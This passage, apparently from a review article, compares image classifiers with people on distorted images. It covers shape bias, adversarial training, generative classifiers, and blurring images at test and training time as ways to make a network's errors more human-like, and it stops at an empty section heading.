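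Some of the disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count small shapes that repeat across a surface as texture, as in their pictures of many bottles, and contrast texture with the shape of the whole object. Burgert and colleagues count small parts and contours as local shape. A network that recognises an object from its small parts could therefore be described as relying on either texture or local shape.

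Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP's pattern of losses was closest to people's, but these losses are averages, so they do not show whether CLIP and people failed on the same pictures. CLIP also had the highest error consistency in the 2021 ranking.

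## Does adversarial training make errors more human?

Adversarial training uses photographs with small changes that people hardly notice but that mislead the network. It makes networks rely more on shape and raises their error consistency with people by roughly 0.05 on the model-vs-human benchmark. It also makes them much worse at recognising objects in low-contrast or noisy images.

### How the training works

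A network may classify a photograph correctly and then fail when someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see. To find such a change, an attacker looks for the alteration δ that makes the answer as wrong as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with the size of δ at most ε.

Here x is the photograph, y is its label, and L is the loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to that label. The budget ε limits how much the photograph may change.

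Adversarial training runs this search throughout learning. For each batch of photographs, the program

1. calculates, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss;
2. takes a small step in that direction, and pulls the change back to the limit if it exceeds the budget;
3. repeats the first two steps several times;
4. adjusts the network's settings to lower the loss on the altered photographs, keeping their original labels.

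The whole procedure therefore looks for settings that

minimise the average, over all photographs, of the largest loss that any δ within the budget can cause.

The search must start again for each batch because alterations that misled the network earlier may no longer work after its settings change. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, used seven search steps per photograph, which makes training require roughly eight times the usual computation.

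Researchers measure the size of δ in two main ways. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it restricts the total change but not where it falls. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it allows every value to change slightly but none to change a lot. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, an l2 limit of 3 allows three black pixels to turn white, or every value to shift by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps. An l-infinity limit of 4/255 allows every value to shift by up to 4 steps.

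Adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary photographs. When Chen and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 3, its accuracy fell from 76 percent to 0.35 percent. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 still classified 36 percent of the attacked pictures correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 58 percent.

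### Why researchers expected more human-like behaviour

The changes that fool ordinary networks barely affect people. A network that withstands them cannot depend on faint patterns that people do not use, so it may have to learn features closer to the ones people do use. Logan Engstrom and collaborators, quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, described adversarial training as "inducing a human prior over the features that models are able to learn". Earlier findings encouraged this view. The pixel changes that most affect an adversarially trained network's answer look meaningful to people, and researchers can use the network to turn one picture gradually into another.

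One weakness in this reasoning is that adversarial training only controls what the network does on images very close to a photograph. Heavy blur or a large loss of contrast changes a picture far more than the perturbation budget allows, so the training gives no guarantee for such images.

People are also less immune to these alterations than the argument assumes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on altered pictures from CIFAR10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, and found that pictures that fool the best robust networks often fool people too. It cites an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) in which alterations designed to fool convolutional networks lowered people's accuracy when they saw the pictures only briefly.

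### Five networks with different budgets

The 2021 benchmark study included five ResNet-50 networks from one source, trained with l2 budgets from 0 to 5. The network with a budget of 0 is effectively an ordinary one and serves as the baseline.

| l2 budget | Accuracy on distorted images | Raw agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 0.654 | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 0.668 | 0.203 |
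| 1 | 54.7% | 0.669 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 53.0% | 0.663 | 0.239 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 0.649 | 0.240 |

Error consistency rose with every increase in the budget, though hardly at all between 3 and 5. The network with the largest budget tied for fourth among the 52 networks on error consistency but ranked 43rd on accuracy. Shape bias also rose with the budget, and Geirhos and colleagues found it higher in the strongly trained networks than in nearly all the others.

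Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless called the result disappointing. They had hoped these networks would cope with distorted images as people do, but found that stronger adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to random distortions. The averages in the table partly hide this, because losses on some datasets cancel gains on others. A budget of 1 did not reduce average accuracy and produced about three quarters of the gain in consistency.

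### Other networks and the other norm

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, extended the comparison to l-infinity training and to more designs. They ran the benchmark on three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2) and on the XCiT family of transformers, all trained only on ImageNet. They matched an l2 budget of 3 with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, based on accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table uses these two budgets.

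| Network | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, l2 | Consistency, l-infinity | Accuracy on distorted images, ordinary | Accuracy, l2 | Accuracy, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.186 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 51.0% | 47.6% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.179 | 0.239 | 0.247 | 54.5% | 53.0% | 53.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 0.192 | 0.243 | 0.240 | 57.3% | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | 0.195 | not tested | 0.241 | 68.9% | not tested | 60.6% |

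In all seven comparisons, consistency rose and average accuracy fell. For the l2 ResNet-50 result, both this study and the 2021 study took their networks from the same source and the scores are identical, so it does not confirm the 2021 result. The l-infinity networks and the other designs add new evidence. The XCiT comparison is the least controlled, since the ordinary and adversarially trained versions came from different teams.

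Larger networks did not always score higher. Among the three adversarially trained transformers, the medium-sized XCiT-M12 scored 0.248 and the largest, XCiT-L12, scored 0.227, although XCiT-L12 was the most accurate on distorted images.

The averages hide very large changes on individual datasets. The next table gives the accuracy of people and the ResNet-50 networks, starting with the datasets where l2 training helped most.

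| Dataset | People | Ordinary | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 17% | 44% | 43% |
| Eidolon I | 61% | 49% | 66% | 64% |
| Silhouette | 75% | 48% | 61% | 59% |
| Eidolon III | 64% | 51% | 63% | 58% |
| Stylized | 47% | 34% | 42% | 43% |
| Phase noise | 55% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Eidolon II | 58% | 53% | 56% | 54% |
| Edge | 87% | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| Low-pass filtering | 56% | 39% | 40% | 39% |
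| Sketch | 92% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Greyscale | 89% | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| Opponent colour | 89% | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Power equalisation | 76% | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| High-pass filtering | 46% | 34% | 26% | 31% |
| Rotation | 85% | 74% | 64% | 64% |
| Uniform noise | 55% | 38% | 26% | 26% |
| Contrast | 66% | 84% | 32% | 29% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 was much more accurate than people on low-contrast images, but the adversarially trained versions were much less accurate than people. The small transformer lost a similar advantage on high-pass images, where people got 46 percent right. Its accuracy fell from 70 percent before adversarial training to 37 percent afterwards.

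The cue-conflict gain remains when failures, which shape bias ignores, are counted. The l2-trained network chose the shape on 44 percent of all the images, two and a half times as often as the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues found a similar change in networks they trained themselves, with adversarial training raising ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 70 percent. To test shape without a competing texture, they made silhouettes from photographs that both versions classified correctly. The ordinary network recognised 4 percent of the silhouettes and the adversarially trained one 22 percent. The ordinary network did better on photographs cut into squares and shuffled, getting 58 percent correct compared with 34 percent for the adversarially trained one.

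### How can consistency rise while accuracy falls?

Gains in consistency on some of the 17 datasets can outweigh losses on others. With l2 training, ResNet-50's accuracy moved closer to people's on 11 datasets and further away on 6. On greyscale and opponent-colour images, the ordinary network had been more accurate than people, and the gap narrowed because accuracy fell.

Most of the 0.060 rise in average kappa across the 17 datasets must come from datasets other than cue-conflict. The l2-trained network's kappa could reach 0.37 on cue-conflict images, while the ordinary ResNet-50's could be at most about 0.12. But even a rise from 0 to 0.37 there would have raised the average by only 0.022.

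Neither study lists error consistency scores for each dataset, but Geirhos and colleagues plot them, and for five datasets they sort all 52 networks by their consistency with people. The table shows the ranks of the five ResNet-50 networks, with 1 as the most consistent.

| l2 budget | Cue conflict | Stylized | Silhouette | Sketch | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 41 | 29 | 33 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 31 | 26 |
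| 1 | 9 | 20 | 9 | 17 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 19 | 20 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 17 |

The network's ranking improved most on cue-conflict and stylized images. The evidence from silhouettes is weaker than it looks, because another ordinary ResNet-50, trained separately, ranked 13th. The budget made little difference on edge images. Rankings do not show how far apart the scores are, and there is no ranking for contrast, noise or the other graded datasets, so the network's consistency with people on those images may have risen or fallen.

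Consistency could even have risen on the datasets where accuracy collapsed. For example, a person might recognise 66 of 100 low-contrast pictures. An ordinary network might recognise 84 and agree with the person on 62, counting pictures that both recognise or both miss. The agreement expected by chance is 61, so kappa is only 0.03. An adversarially trained network might recognise just 32, including 30 that the person recognises. It also agrees with the person on 62 pictures, but the agreement expected by chance is only 44, so kappa is 0.32. The second network has a higher kappa despite being much less accurate, because the few pictures it recognises are ones that people find easy.

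The overall scores follow the same pattern as the invented example. Under l2 training, ResNet-50's raw agreement with people barely changed, from 0.654 to 0.663. The small transformer's fell slightly, from 0.709 to 0.700, while its kappa rose from 0.195 to 0.241. If we treat the benchmark as a single set of images, the agreement expected by chance fell from about 0.58 to 0.56 for ResNet-50 and from 0.64 to 0.60 for the transformer. Most of the gain in kappa therefore comes from this lower chance level, not from agreeing with people on more images.

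The gain is still real, because errors added at random would have lowered kappa. These networks kept nearly all of their agreement with people, so their new errors must have fallen disproportionately on images that people also miss. But "more consistent with people" does not mean "right more often when people are right" here.

### Is the gain larger than the noise?

Klein and colleagues give confidence intervals for single networks but not for the difference between an adversarially trained network and its ordinary counterpart, which is what matters here.

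The two studies together contain two separately trained ordinary versions of each of the three convolutional designs, which allow a rough check on whether chance explains the difference. These six networks scored between 0.176 and 0.208, averaging 0.190. The six adversarially trained versions scored between 0.226 and 0.247, averaging 0.237. The ranges do not overlap, and the difference between the averages is larger than the difference between any two ordinary networks. The steady rise across the five budgets also makes chance an unlikely explanation. However, all the networks were tested on the same images and compared with the same few people, so these results cannot show how large the gain would be with new images or people.

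Pairs of people score 0.43 on the benchmark, according to Wolff and colleagues. L2 training closed 24 percent of the consistency gap between people and an ordinary ResNet-50 that scored 0.179, and l-infinity training closed 27 percent. That ResNet-50 is a weak baseline, and the shares fall to 14 and 18 percent when measured from the other ordinary ResNet-50, which scored 0.208. The averages of the six pairs give about 20 percent, which is probably the fairest single figure and leaves a gap of about 0.19.

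### Does spatial frequency explain the changes?

Gavrikov and colleagues propose an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Low frequencies carry coarse structure, such as the outline of an elephant, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as the wrinkles in its skin.

The researchers argue that because adversarial attacks change fine detail, a network trained against them learns to ignore it and rely on coarse structure. This would account for the shift from texture to shape. The altered training pictures also have almost the same mix of frequencies as ordinary photographs, and they argue that more training on that mix could make a network worse at images with a very different one. They measured each dataset's mix and found that high-pass, low-pass, noisy, low-contrast, rotated and power-equalised images all differ from photographs.

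Seven pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks were compared on those six datasets, and the adversarially trained network was less accurate in 40 of the 42 comparisons. The exceptions were ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 with l2 training, which both did slightly better on blurred images.

Other datasets fit this explanation less well. Phase noise and edge images also have an unusual mix of frequencies, but accuracy rose in four of the seven comparisons on phase noise and five of the seven on edge images. Opponent-colour images have nearly the same mix as photographs, yet every network lost accuracy on them. Those losses may only reflect the networks' lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation does not cover everything, noting that the convolutional networks improved on stylized images while the transformers got worse.

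Rotation is a deeper problem. ResNet-50 lost 10 points on rotated images, but the researchers' measure can't detect rotation. Turning a picture by 90 degrees changes the direction of its details but not how coarse or fine they are, and the measure ignores direction. The difference the researchers measured for rotated images must therefore come from something else, perhaps from which photographs the dataset contains or how its makers prepared them.

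Blurred (low-pass) images are the most informative case. A network that has learned to rely on coarse structure should do well when only coarse structure remains, but ResNet-50's accuracy on these images stayed at 39 or 40 percent, far below the human 56 percent. The second part of the explanation can account for this, since blurred images have an unusual mix of frequencies. However, the two parts then predict opposite results for the same images, which makes the explanation hard to test.

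Evidence from inside the networks is mixed as well. Chen and colleagues measured how abruptly the values in each network's filters change from one position to the next. A smoother filter averages out differences between neighbouring pixels, which blocks fine noise. Adversarial training lowered the average of this roughness from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but raised it slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20. The first layer of the adversarially trained AlexNet filtered out most of the random noise added to photographs, whereas the ordinary AlexNet let it through.

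Filtering out noise early did not guarantee robustness. On ImageNet-C's corrupted images, adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy from 35 to 45 percent but lowered GoogLeNet's from 58 to 39 and ResNet-50's from 57 to 49. Chen and colleagues used only photographs that both versions of a network classified correctly before corruption, so lower accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot explain these losses.

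A simpler explanation for the low-contrast results, which neither study tested, may be that a network trained to ignore small brightness changes also ignores most of what is left of the object. At 5 percent contrast, the whole picture spans only about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 could remove more than half of that span by darkening the lightest parts by 4 steps and lightening the darkest by 4. This might also explain part of the loss on uniform noise, because those images have reduced contrast too.

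None of this directly explains why errors became more like people's. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* mentions one possible link, a finding by Subramanian and colleagues (2023) that people recognise objects from a narrower range of frequencies than networks do. If adversarial training narrows the range a network uses, its errors might become more like people's. Blurring the images would test that idea more directly, because it removes fine detail without an adversarial attack.

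### Robust networks on other tests

Results outside the benchmark are less favourable. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, for each of which a pair of robust networks strongly favoured different categories. Sixty people then chose between two categories for each picture. Because the two networks disagree on every picture, at least one of them must differ from a person's choice.

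The researchers also compared 17 further models with the participants. On average, these models agreed with people on 67.3 percent of the pictures, while people agreed with each other on 81.3 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the models' average was a little over halfway from chance to the human level. These percentages count matching choices of category, so they are not comparable with kappa. The pictures were also designed to make networks disagree, which probably makes the difference look larger than it would be on ordinary pictures.

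Recordings from monkeys support the same conclusion. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* measures, image by image, whether two systems' internal activity leans towards the same answer. Nine adversarially trained networks with different designs closely resembled each other, but differed from ordinary networks and from V4 and IT, two areas late in the monkey's visual pathway. Adversarial training seems to lead different networks to a similar solution, but one that differs from the brain's.

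The relationship might still hold in reverse, with networks that resemble people more being harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 models from Brain-Score. They attacked each with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, using l-infinity budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, and compared accuracy under attack with the models' scores on 106 benchmarks.

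A model's average similarity to people or monkeys predicted little about its accuracy under attack. The average score for matching brain activity explained at most 13 percent of the variation in that accuracy. The average for matching human behaviour explained 7 percent at the smallest attack budget and had no statistically significant relationship at the other two. Many of the individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy under the stronger attacks. Cue-conflict tests were an exception, because models that chose the shape more often were clearly more accurate under attack. This agrees with the experiments on adversarial training.

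The negative correlations need not contradict the gains in error consistency. Adversarial training raises both shape bias and error consistency when the design and the training photographs stay the same. But the 118 models differ in design, training data and method, and networks such as CLIP make more human-like errors without adversarial training. Across such a varied group, human-like behaviour and resistance to attack can be unrelated or even opposed.

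## Does blurring images help, in training or at test time?

When researchers blurred the benchmark's images before passing them to a network, the network's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37 without retraining. Training on blurred images makes networks rely more on shape, but there is little sign that it brings their errors as close to people's as blurring at test time does. The idea of test-time blurring came from an attempt to explain why an image generator made unusually human-like errors.

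### Image generators as classifiers

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used three text-to-image models as classifiers: Google's Imagen and Parti, and Stable Diffusion. These models were built to turn written descriptions into pictures, not to name categories.

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. In training, they receive pictures covered in random noise, together with descriptions of the pictures, and learn to remove the noise. A correct description makes this easier, which is what allows the model to classify. For each test picture, the program

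1. adds a random amount of noise;
2. runs the model once for each of the 16 categories, each time with a description such as "A bad photo of a dog", to remove the noise;
3. measures how far each result is from the original picture;
4. repeats these steps with new noise, and chooses the category whose results were closest to the original overall.

In symbols, it chooses the category c with the lowest average of

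exp(−7t) × ‖x − x̂(c, t)‖².

Here x is the original picture, t is the noise level from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise), and x̂(c, t) is the model's reconstruction. The first factor gives lightly noised copies up to about 1,000 times as much weight as heavily noised ones. The second adds up the squared differences between the original and the reconstruction. Parti instead builds pictures piece by piece, and can directly calculate how probable a picture is under each description.

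The table compares the three generators with CLIP, which it lists twice, once using a single description per category and once using an average over 80 differently worded descriptions.

| Model | Width of input image | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 pixels | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 pixels | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
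| Parti | 256 pixels | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one description | 224 pixels | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions | 224 pixels | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |

Imagen scored 0.31, beating the previous best of 0.28, which CLIP shared with one version of ViT-22B. Imagen's shape bias was slightly higher than the human average of 96 percent.

The result mattered for an old debate about whether the brain recognises objects in one quick pass from image to category or by comparing the image with an internal model of what could have produced it. If a generator made the most human-like errors because it was a generator, that would support the second view.

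Jaini and colleagues also considered a narrower explanation, the noise used in diffusion training. They noticed that the models' reconstructions usually lacked texture, and suggested that learning to remove noise makes a network rely on coarse structure. When they added the same kind of noise to the training images of an ordinary ResNet-50, its shape bias rose from 21 to 57 percent and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.24, while its accuracy hardly changed.

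Adding noise to the test images as well raised shape bias to 78 percent, but lowered accuracy to 43 percent and error consistency to 0.18. The noise therefore plausibly explains much of the shape bias. It explains Imagen's error consistency less well, because the version of ResNet-50 with the highest shape bias made the least human-like errors.

### Imagen's small input

Wolff and colleagues pointed out that Jaini and colleagues had shrunk every test image to 64 × 64 pixels, a step that had received little attention. Jaini and colleagues had to do this because they used only the first of Imagen's three networks, which makes a picture 64 pixels wide that the other two enlarge. A picture of that width can hold at most 32 pairs of light and dark stripes, compared with 112 for the usual width of 224 pixels, so shrinking is a form of low-pass filtering.

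The results for the other two generators fit this explanation. Stable Diffusion and Parti received larger images, and neither had a higher error consistency than CLIP. Both also did better than Imagen on high-pass images, which contain only fine detail. Jaini and colleagues suggested that Imagen did poorly on these images because of how noise levels were weighted, but shrinking the images would have the same effect.

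Shape bias is harder to explain by the small input, because Stable Diffusion and Parti had a shape bias above 90 percent without it. Generative training may contribute, but the wording of the descriptions also matters. CLIP's shape bias was 23 points higher with one description than with 80, and all three generators used only one description.

### Blurring the test images

If the small input explains Imagen's score, removing fine detail should also help a network that doesn't generate images. Wolff and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method on about 2 billion captioned images. They chose it because it behaved the most like people of the models available to them, and they left its settings unchanged.

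They removed detail in two ways. One was to shrink each image and then enlarge it to its original size, so that the network still received the usual number of pixels. The other was Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels. The weights follow a bell curve, and the curve's standard deviation, in pixels, sets the strength of the blur.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
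|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Shrinking the images to Imagen's size was enough to take OpenCLIP past Imagen. Blurring them by 2.5 pixels worked slightly better. This blur removes more detail than shrinking does, because it halves the contrast of a pattern with about 17 pairs of stripes across the image and weakens finer patterns even more.

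The blur closed 60 percent of the gap between OpenCLIP and the human level, or half if the gap is measured from Imagen's score. Adversarial training closed about 20 percent of the gap for ordinary convolutional networks.

Error consistency between the network and people peaked at a blur of about 2.5 pixels and declined with stronger blur, even though the network's shape bias kept rising.

At the best blur, the network's accuracy fell by 6 points, to the same level as people's. This loss alone cannot explain the gain in consistency. By a rough calculation that treats the benchmark as a single set of images, losing the same accuracy through random errors would have lowered kappa from 0.28 to about 0.24. The blur must therefore have caused new errors mainly on images that people also get wrong, or corrected some errors on images that people get right.

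By the same calculation, raw agreement with people rises from about 73 to 75 percent, while the agreement expected by chance falls from 62 to 60 percent. Each change accounts for about half of the gain in kappa. With adversarial training, most of the gain came from the drop in chance agreement.

Blurring also helped almost all the other networks Wolff and colleagues tried, including a ResNet, a BiT-M network, Noisy Student and several other versions of OpenCLIP. The effect was largest for OpenCLIP transformers that cut the image into patches 14 pixels wide instead of 32. The researchers suggest that small patches encourage a network to use fine texture, which blurring removes. For the main OpenCLIP network, they report gains on every type of distortion, whereas the gains from larger training sets in 2021 appeared on only five of the 17 datasets.

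As a check, they also removed coarse structure and kept fine detail. Accuracy dropped sharply, and error consistency was low. So whether filtering makes errors more human-like depends on whether the filter keeps coarse structure or fine detail.

These experiments weaken the argument that Imagen made human-like errors because it was a generator. They do not settle the question, because Imagen cannot take larger images and OpenCLIP was trained on different images. A more direct test would be to blur the images given to Stable Diffusion and Parti and see whether their scores also rise.

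### Training on blurred images

Several groups had already tried adding blur to the training images instead. They reasoned that blur is part of everyday sight, since people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, and objects nearer or farther than the one they are looking at are out of focus. Nearly all the photographs in ImageNet, however, are sharp.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks in three ways: on sharp images only, with weak blur, and with strong blur. They based the weak blur on measurements of where people looked and how far away things were during tasks such as making a sandwich. In this version, about 69 percent of the training images stayed sharp, and most of the rest had a blur of only 1 pixel. For the strong blur, they used sharp images and blurs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels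 equally often.

Training with weak blur raised shape bias only slightly, while strong blur raised it to over 60 percent, still well below the human level. On the model-vs-human benchmark, the networks trained with strong blur agreed best with people, followed by those trained with weak blur. However, Wolff and colleagues reported error consistency well below 0.2 for all these networks, which is no better than an ordinary ResNet-50 scored in the 2021 ranking.

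The gains in accuracy were clearer. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of corruption, including four kinds of random pixel noise that were absent from training. It did not help with reduced contrast, fog, frost or snow. Jang and Tong contrast this with the 2018 finding that training on one distortion rarely helps with another. Their networks trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, whereas most of the 2018 networks trained on a single kind of image from 16 categories. Either difference might explain why blur training helped with other distortions.

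*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) also found that training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images gave the most human-like tolerance of blur. But it found little or no improvement in recognising overall shape, and little benefit from starting with blurred images and moving on to sharp ones. In earlier work, Jang and Tong had found that networks trained in that order soon lost the ability to recognise blurred objects once they moved to sharp images.

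### A training schedule based on human development

Infants' vision is blurry at first and sharpens as they grow. Newborns also see little colour and miss faint differences in brightness. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined decades of measurements into a training schedule that follows human vision from birth to age 25. Early in training, the images are blurred, nearly grey and without faint patterns. All three limits then ease at the rates measured in people.

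A separate step removes faint patterns. A program splits each image into waves of different fineness and deletes every wave whose strength falls below a threshold. The threshold drops as the simulated viewer gets older. Unlike blurring, this can delete coarse patterns if they are weak and keep fine ones if they are strong.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 34 percent. The version that spent longest in the early stages reached 90 percent, and a more balanced version reached 83 percent but lost 4.3 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The researchers then trained networks with only some of the three limits.

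| What developed during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 34% |
| Sharpness only | 41% |
| Sharpness and colour | 44% |
| Sensitivity to faint patterns only | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Blur alone did little to increase shape bias, and most of the increase came from removing faint patterns. Lu and colleagues argue that strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure, whereas faint ones look more like texture. Shape bias was lower when they trained the network on the same range of images but shuffled the simulated ages into random order. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that order hardly helps, but that study varied only blur.

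As blur increased, the balanced network's accuracy fell at roughly the human rate, whereas the ordinary network's fell much faster. This is the closest evidence from Lu and colleagues, who do not report error consistency, but it compares average accuracy rather than errors on individual pictures. Another study based on infant vision, *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), trained networks without labels on videos that gradually gained colour and sharpness. It also measured accuracy, and found better robustness to corrupted images.

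Lu and colleagues tested their networks only on sharp images. Anyone with the trained networks could use the benchmark to calculate their error consistency with people. A high score would show that a network can learn to make human-like errors without having its test images blurred.

### Why did blurring at test time do better?

A network trained on blurred images learns to classify them better. Wolff and colleagues suggest that this training changes which images the network gets wrong. People also have practice with blur, but a network that trains on a million blurred photographs may learn to use traces of detail that people cannot use.

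Blur training also leaves the test images unchanged, so the network can still use their fine detail, even if training has made it more sensitive to coarse structure. Jang and Tong's measurements inside their networks support this. After blur training, individual units responded most to coarser patterns, but in most networks they also responded to a wider range of patterns than before. People seem to use a narrower range, and blurring the test images narrows the network's range by removing fine detail.

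Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on a comparison between different networks. Jang and Tong trained convolutional networks on greyscale ImageNet pictures, while OpenCLIP is a large transformer that already scored 0.28 on unblurred images. The difference between 0.37 and less than 0.2 therefore reflects the networks as well as the use of blur. A fair test would train the same network with and without blur, then test both versions on sharp and blurred images. If Wolff and colleagues are right, blurring the test images should help the version trained on sharp images more.

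Jaini and colleagues came close to running half of such a test, with noise instead of blur. Their ResNet-50 had been trained on noisy images, and adding noise at test time made its errors less human-like. This fits the idea that training on a distortion spoils the benefit of applying it at test time. But the noise also reduced the network's accuracy by a quarter, and noise may be the wrong way to degrade an image.

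### The match with human contrast sensitivity

Wolff and colleagues believe test-time blur works because it imitates the early stages of human vision. Their evidence is the contrast sensitivity function, which describes how easily people see patterns of different fineness. To measure it, experimenters show a grating of light and dark stripes and lower its contrast until the viewer can no longer see the stripes. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest visible contrast.

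With unlimited time, people are most sensitive to gratings of medium fineness. If the gratings flicker quickly, people are most sensitive to coarser ones. Each image in the benchmark appeared abruptly and vanished after 200 milliseconds, and such a flash is mathematically a mixture of many flicker rates, including fast ones. The researchers took a formula for sensitivity that Donald Kelly published in 1979, weighted each flicker rate by its share in a 200-millisecond flash, and combined the results into one curve. On this curve, sensitivity falls as detail gets finer, much as a blur weakens finer detail more.

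They then looked for the Gaussian blur that best matched the curve, by minimising

error = √( ∫ f⁻² (S(f) − G(f))² df / ∫ f⁻² df ).

Here f is the fineness of the pattern in stripe pairs per degree of visual field, S is human sensitivity scaled to a maximum of 1, and G is the share of contrast that the blur lets through. The factor f⁻² gives coarse patterns more weight, because they carry most of the contrast in natural photographs. A blur of about 2.5 pixels matched best, the same strength that had produced the highest error consistency.

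The researchers also used the sensitivity curve as the filter, and OpenCLIP scored 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from its score with the best Gaussian blur. They argue that people who see an image for 200 milliseconds don't get the fine detail a network normally uses, so filtering out that detail gives the network roughly the same information as people.

The match is less precise than it looks, because the fit depends mostly on coarse patterns, which a mild blur barely changes. Under the f⁻² weighting, an error at the coarsest visible pattern (a third of a stripe pair per degree) counts 324 times as much as the same error at 6 pairs per degree. However, the researchers report that the best blur stays about the same with other weightings.

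The sensitivity curve also describes the faintest patterns people can detect. Many edges in a photograph are far stronger, and people may see them well even where their sensitivity is low. Wolff and colleagues cite evidence that networks already have a sensitivity curve like that of people with unlimited viewing time. If so, the filter should supply only the difference between long and short viewing, because using the whole 200-millisecond curve would count part of the human filter twice.

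The explanation predicts that a different filter would give the highest consistency if people saw the images for a different length of time, which experiments could test. Wolff and colleagues did not try longer viewing times because people would make fewer errors, more of those errors would be lapses of attention, and people would start to move their eyes. Shorter flashes would avoid these problems, and the explanation predicts that a stronger blur would work best with them.

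### Did the researchers fit the blur to the benchmark?

Wolff and colleagues tried a range of blur strengths on the benchmark and reported the best one, so the score of 0.37 may be slightly too high. They also chose the main network because it did well on the same benchmark. But blur strength is a single number, and they used the same blur on all 17 datasets, which leaves little room for overfitting. Two other filters give better evidence because their strength was not tuned for the highest score. Shrinking images to 64 × 64 pixels to match Imagen's input size gave 0.35, and filtering with the human sensitivity curve gave 0.365. Most of the gain would therefore remain without the tuned blur.

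The researchers also trained a filter to maximise error consistency. It had 12,544 adjustable values, more than the number of images in the benchmark, and they trained it on all of those images, leaving none to test it on. They limited overfitting by smoothing the filter and pushing its values towards zero. The filter scored 0.38, but the extra 0.01 over Gaussian blur could easily come from overfitting, so the score is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on new images. Its shape is more informative, because nothing in its design forced it to remove fine detail, yet it became a low-pass filter whose effect on images looks the same as that of the best Gaussian blur.

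The people in the benchmark saw the original images, while the network received blurred ones. The score is still valid, because the blur can count as the first processing step of a system that starts from the same image people saw. This difference matters more for the claim that the blur removes the same information as early human vision. If that claim is right, blurring the images by 2.5 pixels before showing them to people for 200 milliseconds should barely change their answers. People's answers on the benchmark's low-pass dataset could be a first check.

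The evidence for test-time blurring comes mainly from one group. Wolff, Rusak and Brendel presented an early version of the finding in a 2024 workshop paper, *Removing High Frequency Information Improves DNN Behavioral Alignment*. All three also worked on the study by Wolff and colleagues that appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2026, so the two are not independent. No other group appears to have published a replication yet, either on the same benchmark or with new images and observers.

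## When the scores improve, do networks give the same wrong answers as people?

Adversarial training and blurred test images both raise a network's error consistency with people. However, error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong answer each observer gives, so the network could still be mistaking objects for different things than people do.

Researchers have compared wrong answers much less often than scores. They have found clear differences between people and ordinary networks, and training on distorted images seems to reduce some of these differences. None of these studies covers adversarially trained networks or networks that receive blurred images.

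### Same errors, different answers

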